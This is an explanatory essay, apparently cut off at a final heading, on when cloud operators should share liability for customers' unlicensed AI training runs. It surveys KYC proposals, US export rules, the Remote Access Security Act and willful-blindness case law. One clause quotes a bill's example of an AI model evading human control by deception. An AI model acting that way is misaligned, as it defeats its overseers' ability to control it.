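# Red-flag and willful-blindness standards for cloud operators hosting unlicensed AI training

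## Cloud operators, AI training licences and the question of what an operator must know

A cloud operator rents out computing power in data centres it runs. If governments come to require a licence for the largest AI training runs, operators will often be the first outsiders able to notice an unlicensed run. The law will then need a rule for when an operator that noticed, or should have noticed, shares the blame. Export control, banking and copyright law already have such rules, based on the ideas of red flags and willful blindness. A red flag is a sign that a transaction may be unlawful, and it obliges a company to inquire before proceeding. Willful blindness means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it.

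Suppose a new customer rents 4,000 AI chips from a cloud operator for ninety days and gives the purpose on the order form as "research and product development". It pays on time, runs the chips day and night, copies its files away at the end and closes the account. Months later a regulator finds that the customer spent the ninety days training a large AI model and never applied for the licence that the law required for a training run of that size. The customer is plainly in breach. The operator's position is harder to judge. It supplied the machines, took the money and had the order form on file throughout, but it never saw the model, and its contract probably forbade it to look.

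What should the operator be held responsible for? The example is invented, and no international licence for AI training exists yet, but the rest describes an ordinary commercial rental.

### What an operator sells and what it can see

The service in the example is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. The operator maintains the building, the power supply, the chips and the network that connects them, while the customer decides what the chips compute. That may be training, which produces or improves a model from data, or inference, which uses the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's questions.

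Regulators usually measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). If the 4,000 chips in the example are comparable to Nvidia's H100 and run at about 40 per cent of their rated speed, they perform slightly more than 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. The customer would then be just over the threshold if the imagined law required a licence above 10^25 FLOP.

Egan and Heim (2023) made the fullest early case for putting operators at the centre of enforcement, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They argue that training a leading model takes so much computing power that most developers find it impractical to build their own data centres, so they rent from a small number of large companies. Those companies bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into FLOP, so an operator can estimate how much computation a customer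 has bought without opening any files. The operator's sales staff have also normally negotiated an order of this size, because chips are scarce, the customer wants thousands of them wired together in one place, and the price runs to tens of millions of dollars. On this account, the operator in the example knew about the size of the job before it began.

Renting also appeals to regulators because an operator can end a rental at any moment, whereas a government that allows a chip to be exported cannot recall it or control what its new owner does with it. Heim and Egan (2023) made this point to the US Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, two months after their first paper.

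Operators can see only part of what their customers do, and this matters more for liability than for the purpose Egan and Heim had in mind. Training and large-scale inference both use a great deal of computing power, so an operator cannot distinguish them by the chip-hours billed. A customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and some operators sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Some of the computing power a developer rents also goes to trials and refinements, and Egan and Heim estimated the total at two to four times that of the final training run. They suggested that the type of cluster, the way its chips are networked and perhaps the pattern of network traffic could help to distinguish training from inference, but left most of that for later research.

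### The know-your-customer proposal and what became of it

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are and who owns them, and to check riskier customers more thoroughly. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI, and Egan and Heim developed the idea into a scheme. It would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which they proposed to set at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. They wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms could justify lowering it and better safeguards could justify raising it.

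A customer approaching the threshold would have to identify itself, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it), and explain in general terms why it wanted the chips. The operator would check the answers against government registers, keep records and track the customer's total chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Operators would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Possible signs would include close ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

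Egan and Heim acknowledged that AI developers could evade such a scheme by splitting a project between accounts or operators, just as some bank customers split their money into smaller sums to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000, a practice called structuring. Weak enforcement could also undermine the scheme, as it did in banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

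The scheme only partly settles what an operator must know. It assigns the operator duties and penalises it for neglecting them, but barely addresses an operator that performed those duties, formed a suspicion and carried on. Egan and Heim called for "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance" without settling what makes non-compliance deliberate. They did identify the operator as the point where a licensing law would apply. If regulations took effect at a set amount of computing power, the operator would be a "natural checkpoint" and could confirm that a customer met the rules before granting access.

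The US government took up the idea almost at once. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US operators to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations. Heim and Egan supported that figure because it excluded models existing at the time and would cover the next generation, but they also wanted the reports to cover other kinds of dangerous models.

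Commerce published its proposed rule in January 2024 (reproduced in Justia, 2024). The rule combined the new reporting duty with an older plan, from a 2021 executive order, for operators to verify the identity of foreign account holders. It also included a mental element, which the academic proposal had lacked. An operator would have to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in the training of such a model. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability, and an enforcer could infer that awareness from willful blindness.

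The compulsory scheme stalled there. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and two months later AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let operators voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) by the news agency IANS. That a bill allowing voluntary reports was seen as progress suggests that little of the duty to report had survived. Export control has moved further. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a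 supplier has needed a licence to export advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide large-scale computing power to companies headquartered in China. This licence covers the export of chips, not the training of models.

### Proposals for a training licence

No treaty requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model, and no international body could issue one. Proposals for such a licence would put cloud operators in rather different positions.

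In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave individual companies to their national regulators. A country would earn certification by enforcing agreed standards at home. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export AI chips to them. A cloud operator would be subject to its own government's licensing law, but it would have foreign customers, and its government could lose its certification.

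The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, and track AI chips to verify compliance. No licence would be available for runs above the cap. Because these runs would be forbidden to everyone, an operator's ignorance that it was hosting one would be much less plausible than in a system where some large runs are lawful.

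The most prominent recent call came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined US legislation that would include a government power to block risky training, but rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under a power to block, a developer may go ahead until the government stops it, whereas a licensing system requires permission first. Cloud operators could find a blocking system easier to comply with, provided the government tells them which runs it has stopped.

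What an operator could be expected to know would depend largely on what triggers the power. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's legislative proposals, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft reserved blocking for models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An operator can count FLOP but has no means of estimating how many people a half-trained model might one day hurt. It can therefore be expected to notice when training passes a licensing threshold set in FLOP, but under a law that depends on predicted harm it would have almost nothing to notice until somebody else had made the prediction.

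### The ladder of fault

To know that a training run is unlicensed, an operator has to know three things: that the job is training, that it is large enough to need a licence, and that the customer has none. Its billing records are strong evidence of the job's size but only weak evidence of whether it is training. They don't show whether the customer has a licence, so the operator must ask the customer or consult a government register, if one exists. In the opening case it did neither. Whether that makes it liable depends on the standard of fault. The law has several, which can be ranked by how much the enforcer must prove about anyone's state of mind. Standards that require less proof make the operator liable in more situations.

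| Standard | The operator is liable if it | The opening case on this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | was in fact aware that the training was unlicensed | The customer's engineer tells the account manager that there is no licence, and the manager keeps the chips running. |
| Willful blindness | believed this highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | A compliance officer is all but sure, drafts an email asking for the licence, and deletes it so as not to get an answer. |
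| Recklessness | consciously ignored a substantial risk of it | Staff remark that the job could well be an unlicensed training run, and leave it there because the customer pays well. |
| Negligence | failed to notice a risk that a reasonable operator would have noticed | Nobody connects the size of the order with the vague purpose, though a competent reviewer would have. |
| Strict liability | hosted the training, whatever it knew | The operator asks for the licence, receives a convincing forgery and checks it with care. It is liable anyway. |

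In every row, the customer rents the same chips and trains the same model. The rows differ only in what happened inside the operator, and most of that leaves no trace unless somebody wrote it down.

Many laws apply to a company that had "reason to know" something, but the phrase has no fixed place on the ladder. In some laws it means what a reasonable person would have inferred from the facts, which is close to negligence. US export rules tie it to awareness of a high probability, which is much closer to willful blindness. A drafter who copies the phrase from one law into another may unintentionally move the standard by two rungs.

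Rule-writers, compliance officers and enforcers face the question of what an operator must know at different times. Rule-writers have to choose a standard before any case has arisen, knowing that one requiring a high degree of knowledge rewards operators for not looking, while one requiring little gives them reason to pry into customers' work or turn customers away. An operator's compliance officer, with perhaps a day to decide on an order, cares less about the name of the standard than about which facts call for a question, what counts as an adequate reply, and when to refuse or cut off service. An enforcer may be working years later, when the customer has gone and the model is finished, and has to show from contracts, billing records and old emails what the operator's staff understood during the training.

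## Finding out whether renting out computing power is regulated at all

These standards of fault matter only if a law covers the rental itself, and US export control does not cover most rentals of AI chips. By default, it does not treat renting out computing power as an export. The exceptions depend on what the operator knows about the customer's purpose, or on conditions the government attached to the chips when it allowed their export. The House of Representatives has twice passed a bill that would let the government require licences for the rental itself, but neither version is known to have become law.

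### Why a rental is not an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. In October 2008 BIS received questions about cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the user. For example, a customer in Shanghai can run a program on a chip that stays in Virginia.

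The opinion also settled two smaller points in the operators' favour. The operator is not the exporter when a customer exports the results of its computation, because the customer gets the main benefit. The operator also need not ask about the customer's nationality, because the service lies outside the regulations, whereas a know-your-customer rule would require almost the opposite.

BIS extended this reasoning twice. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which could have caused problems for operators whose foreign engineers can see customers' data. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS concluded in 2011 that an operator needs no deemed-export licence for such staff, because it is not the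 exporter of the data. In the export-law blog post *Once More Unto the Breach*, Burns (2011) saw "no clear victor" in the agency's second battle with cloud computing. The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with software that customers use online without downloading. Such use is not an export of software, although technology may still cross a border.

Latham & Watkins describe these letters as fact-specific and never intended as a complete set of rules for the cloud, and the facts of 2009 were unlike a large AI rental. The inquirer had told BIS that the operator could not see which application the customer was running, and that the system spread work across so many machines that nobody could tell which one a user was on. BIS relied on the second point when it waived a restriction on who may remotely use certain exported computers. An operator that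 reserves 4,000 particular chips for one customer could hardly make that claim. The letters' main conclusion is more secure because it rests on the operator shipping nothing, which is also true of a large rental.

### Exceptions that depend on what the operator knows

Even in 2009 the exemption had limits. An operator that sends controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to a customer is exporting them, and the usual export rules apply. More importantly, the EAR restrict some services by "US persons" (broadly, American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States) even when nobody exports anything, and BIS confirmed that cloud computing was one of these services. An operator therefore needed a licence if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological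 weapons work anywhere.

BIS applied the same kind of reasoning to AI sixteen years later. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) listed three situations in which a company may need a licence. All three involve training AI models for parties headquartered in Macau or in a "Country Group D:5" country, a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China:

- A company exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud operator, knowing that the operator will use them for such training.
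- A company transfers chips that a cloud operator or similar party already has, by changing their end use or end user, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training.
- A US person provides any "support", or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that this will serve such training or may assist it.

The clause on support applies most directly to cloud operators, since a US company performs a contract whenever it rents out chips, wherever the chips are. "May assist" requires a weaker connection than the 2009 wording, "directly assist". The clause on transfers might also cover rentals, because a new tenant on the same machines is arguably a new end user. BIS did not specify whether a new tenant counts as one, and the 2009 opinion suggests it does not.

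BIS introduced this list by saying that the licence requirement may arise when there is "knowledge" that the model will serve a weapons-of-mass-destruction or military-intelligence end use or end user. The list therefore does not require a licence for all AI training on behalf of a Chinese company, although it seems to when read on its own. For the requirement to apply, the operator must know both whom the training is for and what the model is for. Company records and a few questions will often reveal the customer's headquarters. The model's purpose is much harder to establish, because the same general-purpose model can serve a bank or an intelligence agency.

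Suppose the customer in the opening case was a subsidiary of a Shanghai software company, and the operator knew about the parent and guessed that the job was training, but had no indication of a military purpose. The operator would not have needed a licence under the policy statement. It would have needed one to continue if the customer's engineer had told the account manager that the model was for a Chinese military-intelligence agency. Many real cases would fall between these two, with warning signs but no admission. BIS published a list of red flags for such cases on the same day as the policy statement and warned exporters not to "self-blind". The size of the training run doesn't matter in either version, nor does whether the customer had permission to train. The statement would not cover an American start-up training a model for its own American customers, however large the run.

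BIS may also add foreign companies to the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts exports to them, for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses on behalf of Chinese parties, even if nobody has violated the EAR. A foreign operator could therefore lose its supply of American chips without anyone having to prove what it knew.

### Conditions attached to exported chips

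BIS can also regulate rentals by setting conditions when it licenses a chip for export. It did so in January 2026 for a narrow group of chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review of applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China. Before that, BIS presumed it would refuse such applications.

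Covington (2026), a law firm, explained that several of the conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely. An exporter applying for a licence must affirm that no military or blacklisted party will get remote access. It must describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures, which have to be robust enough to stop prohibited remote use. It must also name any intended remote customers who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other jurisdictions. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must certify that the recipient will not pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users outside the licence. The recipient also may not give prohibited users remote access to anything trained on the chips.

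This is close to the customer vetting that Egan and Heim wanted, except that the Chinese buyer is the operator and the exporter makes the promises, partly on information from the buyer. An exporter that certifies something false would itself be in trouble, but the conditions don't set a general standard for what operators must know about their tenants. They apply only to chips going from the United States to China or Macau under these licences, and there may be few such chips. Covington noted reports that the Chinese government had told companies it would not approve H200 imports, with exceptions for users such as academic institutions.

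The interim rule of November 2026, on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, has a broader scope, but it also applies to the exporter and depends on what the exporter knows.

The most ambitious attempt to control chips worldwide was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Representative Gabe Amo said in a House debate in January 2026 that President Trump had rescinded the rule, but that month Covington still found a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips in the regulations. BIS was enforcing it for certain groups of countries, including China, but not elsewhere, and a separate requirement covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from after June 2026 by the think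 tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also described the Diffusion Rule as unenforced, not repealed. A compliance officer may therefore come across a licence requirement that the government has said it will not enforce, though an agency can withdraw such an announcement more easily than it can write a new rule.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can therefore often rent chips it is not allowed to buy. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, called these rentals "perfectly legal" under US law at the time, even when the data centre is in the United States. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese operator.

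Tan observed that INF Tech had far too few chips to train a new leading model, though enough to adapt an existing one. But a rental that is small compared with the largest American clusters could still exceed a licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and do so lawfully under export control. One B200 does the work of about 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, so if INF Tech's chips were B200s, they equalled about 5,750 H100s. The 4,000 chips in the opening case needed only ninety days to pass 10^25 FLOP.

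Nobody knows how much computing power China has in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same peak speed as one H100. The newsletter assigned a range of sizes to each known or suspected cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran many random draws from those ranges. The biggest variable was a single project in the Malaysian state of Johor, involving ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

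King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total of reported rentals. The upper figure is the capacity that anyone could have rented. To calculate it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out and chips reserved for the leading US developers, and made some further adjustments. King thought the true Chinese figure was probably near the bottom of the range. That fits ChinaTalk's estimate, but both relied heavily on published reports of particular deals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. King calculated that even the lower figure would increase China's computing power by about 60 per cent.

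Sources also disagree about how useful this capacity is for training. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use it for large training runs, because of communication delays over long distances. That is hard to reconcile with Tan's account that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Smuggling gets more attention than renting but may supply China with less computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That range overlaps too much with the estimated range for renting to say for certain which channel is larger. The two pose different problems for enforcers because most of the renting is reportedly lawful.

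The US government may have left this channel open on purpose. Tan suggested that the rentals earn money for American companies, preserve the threat of cutting off access, which the government can use only once, and possibly let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. New controls could also push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips. But a ban on selling a chip achieves much less if the same customer can rent one. Tan expected that the United States would eventually have to restrict cloud access in some form if it kept trying to deny China frontier AI.

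### The Remote Access Security Act

The objection persuaded the House, which passed a first Remote Access Security Act in September 2024. That bill stalled in the Senate, and the House passed a second on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The sponsor, Mike Lawler, complained that China could use American technology through the cloud despite the controls on physical exports. Four senators had introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. The Senate bill and the second House bill would both amend the export control statute so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items, but their texts differ substantially.

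| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault wording in the definition | Access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" | None |
| Criminal liability | An express clause preserves the existing fault requirement | No such clause |
| Who uses the item | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including companies whose ultimate parent is there |
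| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Only Infrastructure as a Service |
| Risk that Commerce must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No expiry date | Ten years |

Neither bill would by itself require a licence. As Latham & Watkins pointed out, BIS would first have to write regulations specifying the items, the licence requirements and the policy for reviewing applications. Neither bill mentions a FLOP threshold. The Senate bill comes closer to addressing AI training. Its examples of serious risk include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to obtain, carries out automated cyberattacks or evades human control by deception.

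The Senate's narrower scope leaves a gap, according to IAPS. It covers Infrastructure as a Service, where a customer rents bare machines, but not training the same model on a managed platform, where the operator also supplies the software for building it. IAPS recommended adding such platforms. The House text appears to cover even finished software that people use online, so it may also cover AI models themselves. That possibility gained practical importance in June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic requiring licences to export two of its models.

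Members of the House may not have noticed how broad their bill was. In the debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cosponsor Michael Baumgartner said the bill defined remote access as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. His description fits the Senate text, but the House definition covers foreign persons of every nationality, so BIS could choose to regulate a rental to a company in Toronto.

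The bill has made little visible progress since. In March it was before the Senate Banking Committee. On 17 June Lawler proposed adding the House text, with its fault wording unchanged, to the annual defence bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed the defence bill in July, according to the Office of the Speaker's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but it is unclear whether the bill included Lawler's amendment. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate's work on the defence bill had stalled at that point. An operator deciding on an order today should assume that BIS does not yet have the new power, and check again before a long contract begins.

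### Whose negligence?

If the House text became law, it would be unclear whether its four fault words, which range from purpose down to negligence, set the standard of fault for cloud operators. The text defines remote access as access on one of those bases "by a foreign person", and the foreign person is usually the customer, not the operator.

On that natural reading, the words describe the customer's state of mind and add almost nothing to the definition, because a customer that signs a contract for 4,000 chips and runs them for ninety days is using them on purpose. The definition would then not address what the operator knew. BIS would have to set a standard for the operator's knowledge in its regulations, within the limits of the existing statute, and could choose one well above or below negligence.

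The other reading applies the words to the operator. Later clauses of the bill give this reading some support, because they extend licensing and penalties to anyone who provides remote access. An operator could also easily be negligent in letting someone use a large AI cluster, whereas negligent use of one is hard to imagine. This reading would make a careless operator liable to civil penalties, but not to prosecution unless it also met the existing criminal standard. It would also protect an operator that checked a forged document with proper care and was deceived, because the operator would not have been even negligent and the access would therefore fall outside the definition.

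The clause preserving the criminal standard suggests that the drafters expected the fault words to affect civil liability, but it does not resolve the matter, because the criminal provisions, as amended, would apply both to those who use remote access and to those who provide it. None of the four members who spoke in the debate mentioned the fault words. The Senate text avoids the problem by giving BIS power over the "provision of remote access" without adding fault words, which leaves the standard to the rest of export control law. The House could keep its fault words and remove the doubt with a small change that attaches them to the person who provides the access.

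## Telling willful blindness from ignorance

The export rules that can apply to cloud operators today mostly depend on what the operator knows, and a customer training a model without a licence has good reason to hide it. Operators will therefore seldom have actual knowledge, and an enforcer will often have to rely on willful blindness. An operator that rented out 4,000 chips and asked no questions might have been willfully blind or just ignorant, and its contracts and bills would look the same in both cases.

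### Jewell and the Model Penal Code

*United States v. Jewell*, a 1976 Ninth Circuit drug case, strongly influenced the modern American doctrine of willful blindness. Jewell had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. A stranger who gave his name only as Ray had offered him $100 in a Tijuana bar to drive the car. Jewell testified that he did not know the drugs were there. The jury could have decided that he was lying, or that he knew about the compartment, had a good idea what was in it, and avoided checking so that he could deny responsibility if officers found the drugs.

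The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was ignorant, provided his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeal judges approved the instruction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. They also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, drug traffickers would make sure their couriers never had any. A cloud operator could keep its sales staff ignorant in the same way.

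The majority relied on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote for legislatures to adapt. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, even if they made no effort to stay ignorant. The exception is a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist, however foolish that belief is.

Anthony Kennedy, then an appeal judge, dissented with three colleagues because the jury instruction mentioned neither the high probability nor the sincere belief. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent because nothing suggests that it contains drugs. Cloud operators need this protection more than most businesses, since nearly all of them have a policy of not looking at what customers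 compute. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both of the missing safeguards and bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

### The two-part test of Global-Tech

The U.S. Supreme Court set out its own test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's American patent, and Pentalpha began selling the copies to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe the patent, a claim that requires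 knowledge of the infringement.

Eight justices held that willful blindness counts as knowledge and has two requirements. The defendant must personally think it highly probable that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both. It had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive held American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually don't carry American patent markings. The Court could think of no motive for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". A cloud operator would do much the same if it asked an outside law firm to review a customer but didn't disclose how many chip-hours the customer had used.

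The first requirement excludes many operators that behave badly. An operator that thinks there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that a run is unlicensed, and hosts it anyway, may be reckless, but it does not believe that this is highly probable. An operator that never thinks about licences is at most negligent. The Court did not set a percentage for "high probability", but it rejected the lower court's test partly because any "known risk" was enough to meet it.

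An enforcer does not have to prove knowledge of every fact through willful blindness. Pentalpha clearly knew that its customers were selling the fryers in the United States, so the Court needed the doctrine only to establish knowledge of the patent. In a cloud case, billing records might prove that the operator actually knew the size of the job, so the enforcer would need willful blindness only for the missing licence. But uncertainty compounds when several facts are in doubt. If an operator estimates an 80 per cent chance that a job is training and an 80 per cent chance that the customer has no licence, the chance that both are true is 64 per cent, assuming the two are independent.

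The second requirement is less clear. The Court said that the lower court's other phrase, "deliberate indifference", was too weak because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowing. Yet the appeal court decisions it cited as agreeing with its test include one about a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate" suspicious facts, and another about strong suspicion combined with "active indifference". A conscious decision not to ask a question may therefore count as a deliberate action, though never getting round to asking probably does not.

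The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could extend beyond patents and set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge. That prospect alarmed critics. The Heritage Foundation's *The Supreme Court's Willful Blindness Doctrine Opens the Door to More Wrongful Criminal Convictions* cited an appeal court's warning that juries may use willful-blindness instructions to convict people who were merely careless. Cloud operators face this danger because old usage charts look far more incriminating once everyone knows that a customer was training without a licence.

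Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. A company can believe that infringement is highly probable and still conclude that it is not infringing. Kennedy also doubted that people who are willfully blind are always as guilty as those who know. A defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is testifying falsely may be less culpable than one who knowingly arranges the lie, so perhaps the reasons for staying blind matter. He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary, because a jury can often infer actual knowledge from the same evidence.

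The majority answered that people who know enough to blind themselves can almost be said to know the fact. It cited the doctrine's long history, including an 1899 case about a bank officer who certified a cheque while purposely not finding out whether the customer had the money. (Kennedy read that case more narrowly, as allowing a court to infer bad intent from the circumstances.) It also saw no reason for patent law to protect companies that encourage infringement and take steps to avoid knowing about it. These are good answers to the charge that the doctrine was new, but they do not address the example of the defence lawyer. The majority never explained how the doctrine applies to someone who has a respectable reason for not looking. Cloud operators often have such a reason, because customers pay them for confidentiality.

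### The export definition, phrase by phrase

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" for US export rules in section 772.1 of the EAR. This definition is older than Global-Tech and differs from it in ways that mostly favour the enforcer.

| Wording in the EAR | Effect in the EAR | Position under Global-Tech |
|---|---|---|
| "reason to know", "reason to believe" | Variants of "know" with the same meaning | The Court classed what a defendant merely should have known as negligence |
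| "positive knowledge" that a circumstance exists or is "substantially certain to occur" | Actual knowledge, including knowledge of the future | Actual knowledge suffices, but the case concerned a patent that already existed |
| "an awareness of a high probability" of its existence or future occurrence | Knowledge in itself | Only the first of two requirements |
| "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" | Evidence of that awareness | Deliberate indifference to a known risk is not enough |
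| "willful avoidance of facts" | Evidence of that awareness | The second requirement, which every case must meet |

The words about the future matter because an operator usually decides whether to accept an order before the customer has computed anything. The operator can have knowledge when it signs if it is aware of a high probability that the customer will use the chips for a forbidden purpose.

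The definition leaves out the Model Penal Code's exception for someone who actually believes the opposite. This probably changes few results, since an operator that sincerely believes its customer has a licence can hardly also be aware of a high probability that it doesn't. But the operator has no express exception to rely on, and may have to persuade an investigator that its belief was sincere.

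A bigger difference is that the EAR does not require avoidance. An enforcer can infer knowledge from either conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. On the natural reading, an operator can therefore have knowledge without having done anything to stay ignorant. If its staff understand facts that point strongly to a forbidden use and carry on regardless, their inaction is conscious disregard. The same operator might escape liability under Global-Tech. BIS guidance fits the stricter reading, since under it companies should take account of any abnormal circumstances and decide whether they amount to red flags, which they cannot do by simply waiting.

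The EAR do not punish every operator that does nothing, however. The disregarded facts must be "known to a person", and the disregard must show awareness of a high probability, not just of some risk. This separates conscious disregard in the EAR from ordinary recklessness. An operator whose staff never put the facts together has not consciously disregarded them. Whether an enforcer may combine what different employees knew is a problem of proof. An operator that collects very little customer information will also know few facts it could disregard, so the enforcer would have to show that it collected so little on purpose.

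The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to lower this standard in 2004. Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed that a company would know a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not". It would also have deleted the words "known to the person" and made clear that knowledge could be inferred from grounds other than disregard and avoidance. The operator in the opening case, with its huge order and vague statement of purpose, would have been at much greater risk under that wording, because nobody would have had to prove what its staff believed.

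BIS presented "more likely than not" as a clarification because companies strongly committed to compliance already stop at that point. Even if careful companies do behave this way, it does not follow that the law required the same of everyone else. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2006), BIS received 18 comments, nine of them from associations, and the most common opinion was that the changes were substantive. BIS dropped the proposal in October 2006, concluding that it would make the rules neither clearer nor more effective. Whether a law on AI training should go further than willful blindness is a question of policy.

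The old definition gives BIS ample grounds for enforcement. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) observed that the agency's three AI chip documents of May 2025 all depend on awareness of a high probability, and expected BIS to use that phrase as a basis for future enforcement. The firm also expected chip suppliers to question foreign data centres more closely, to protect themselves from being accused of such awareness.

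### Knowing about some customers and knowing about one

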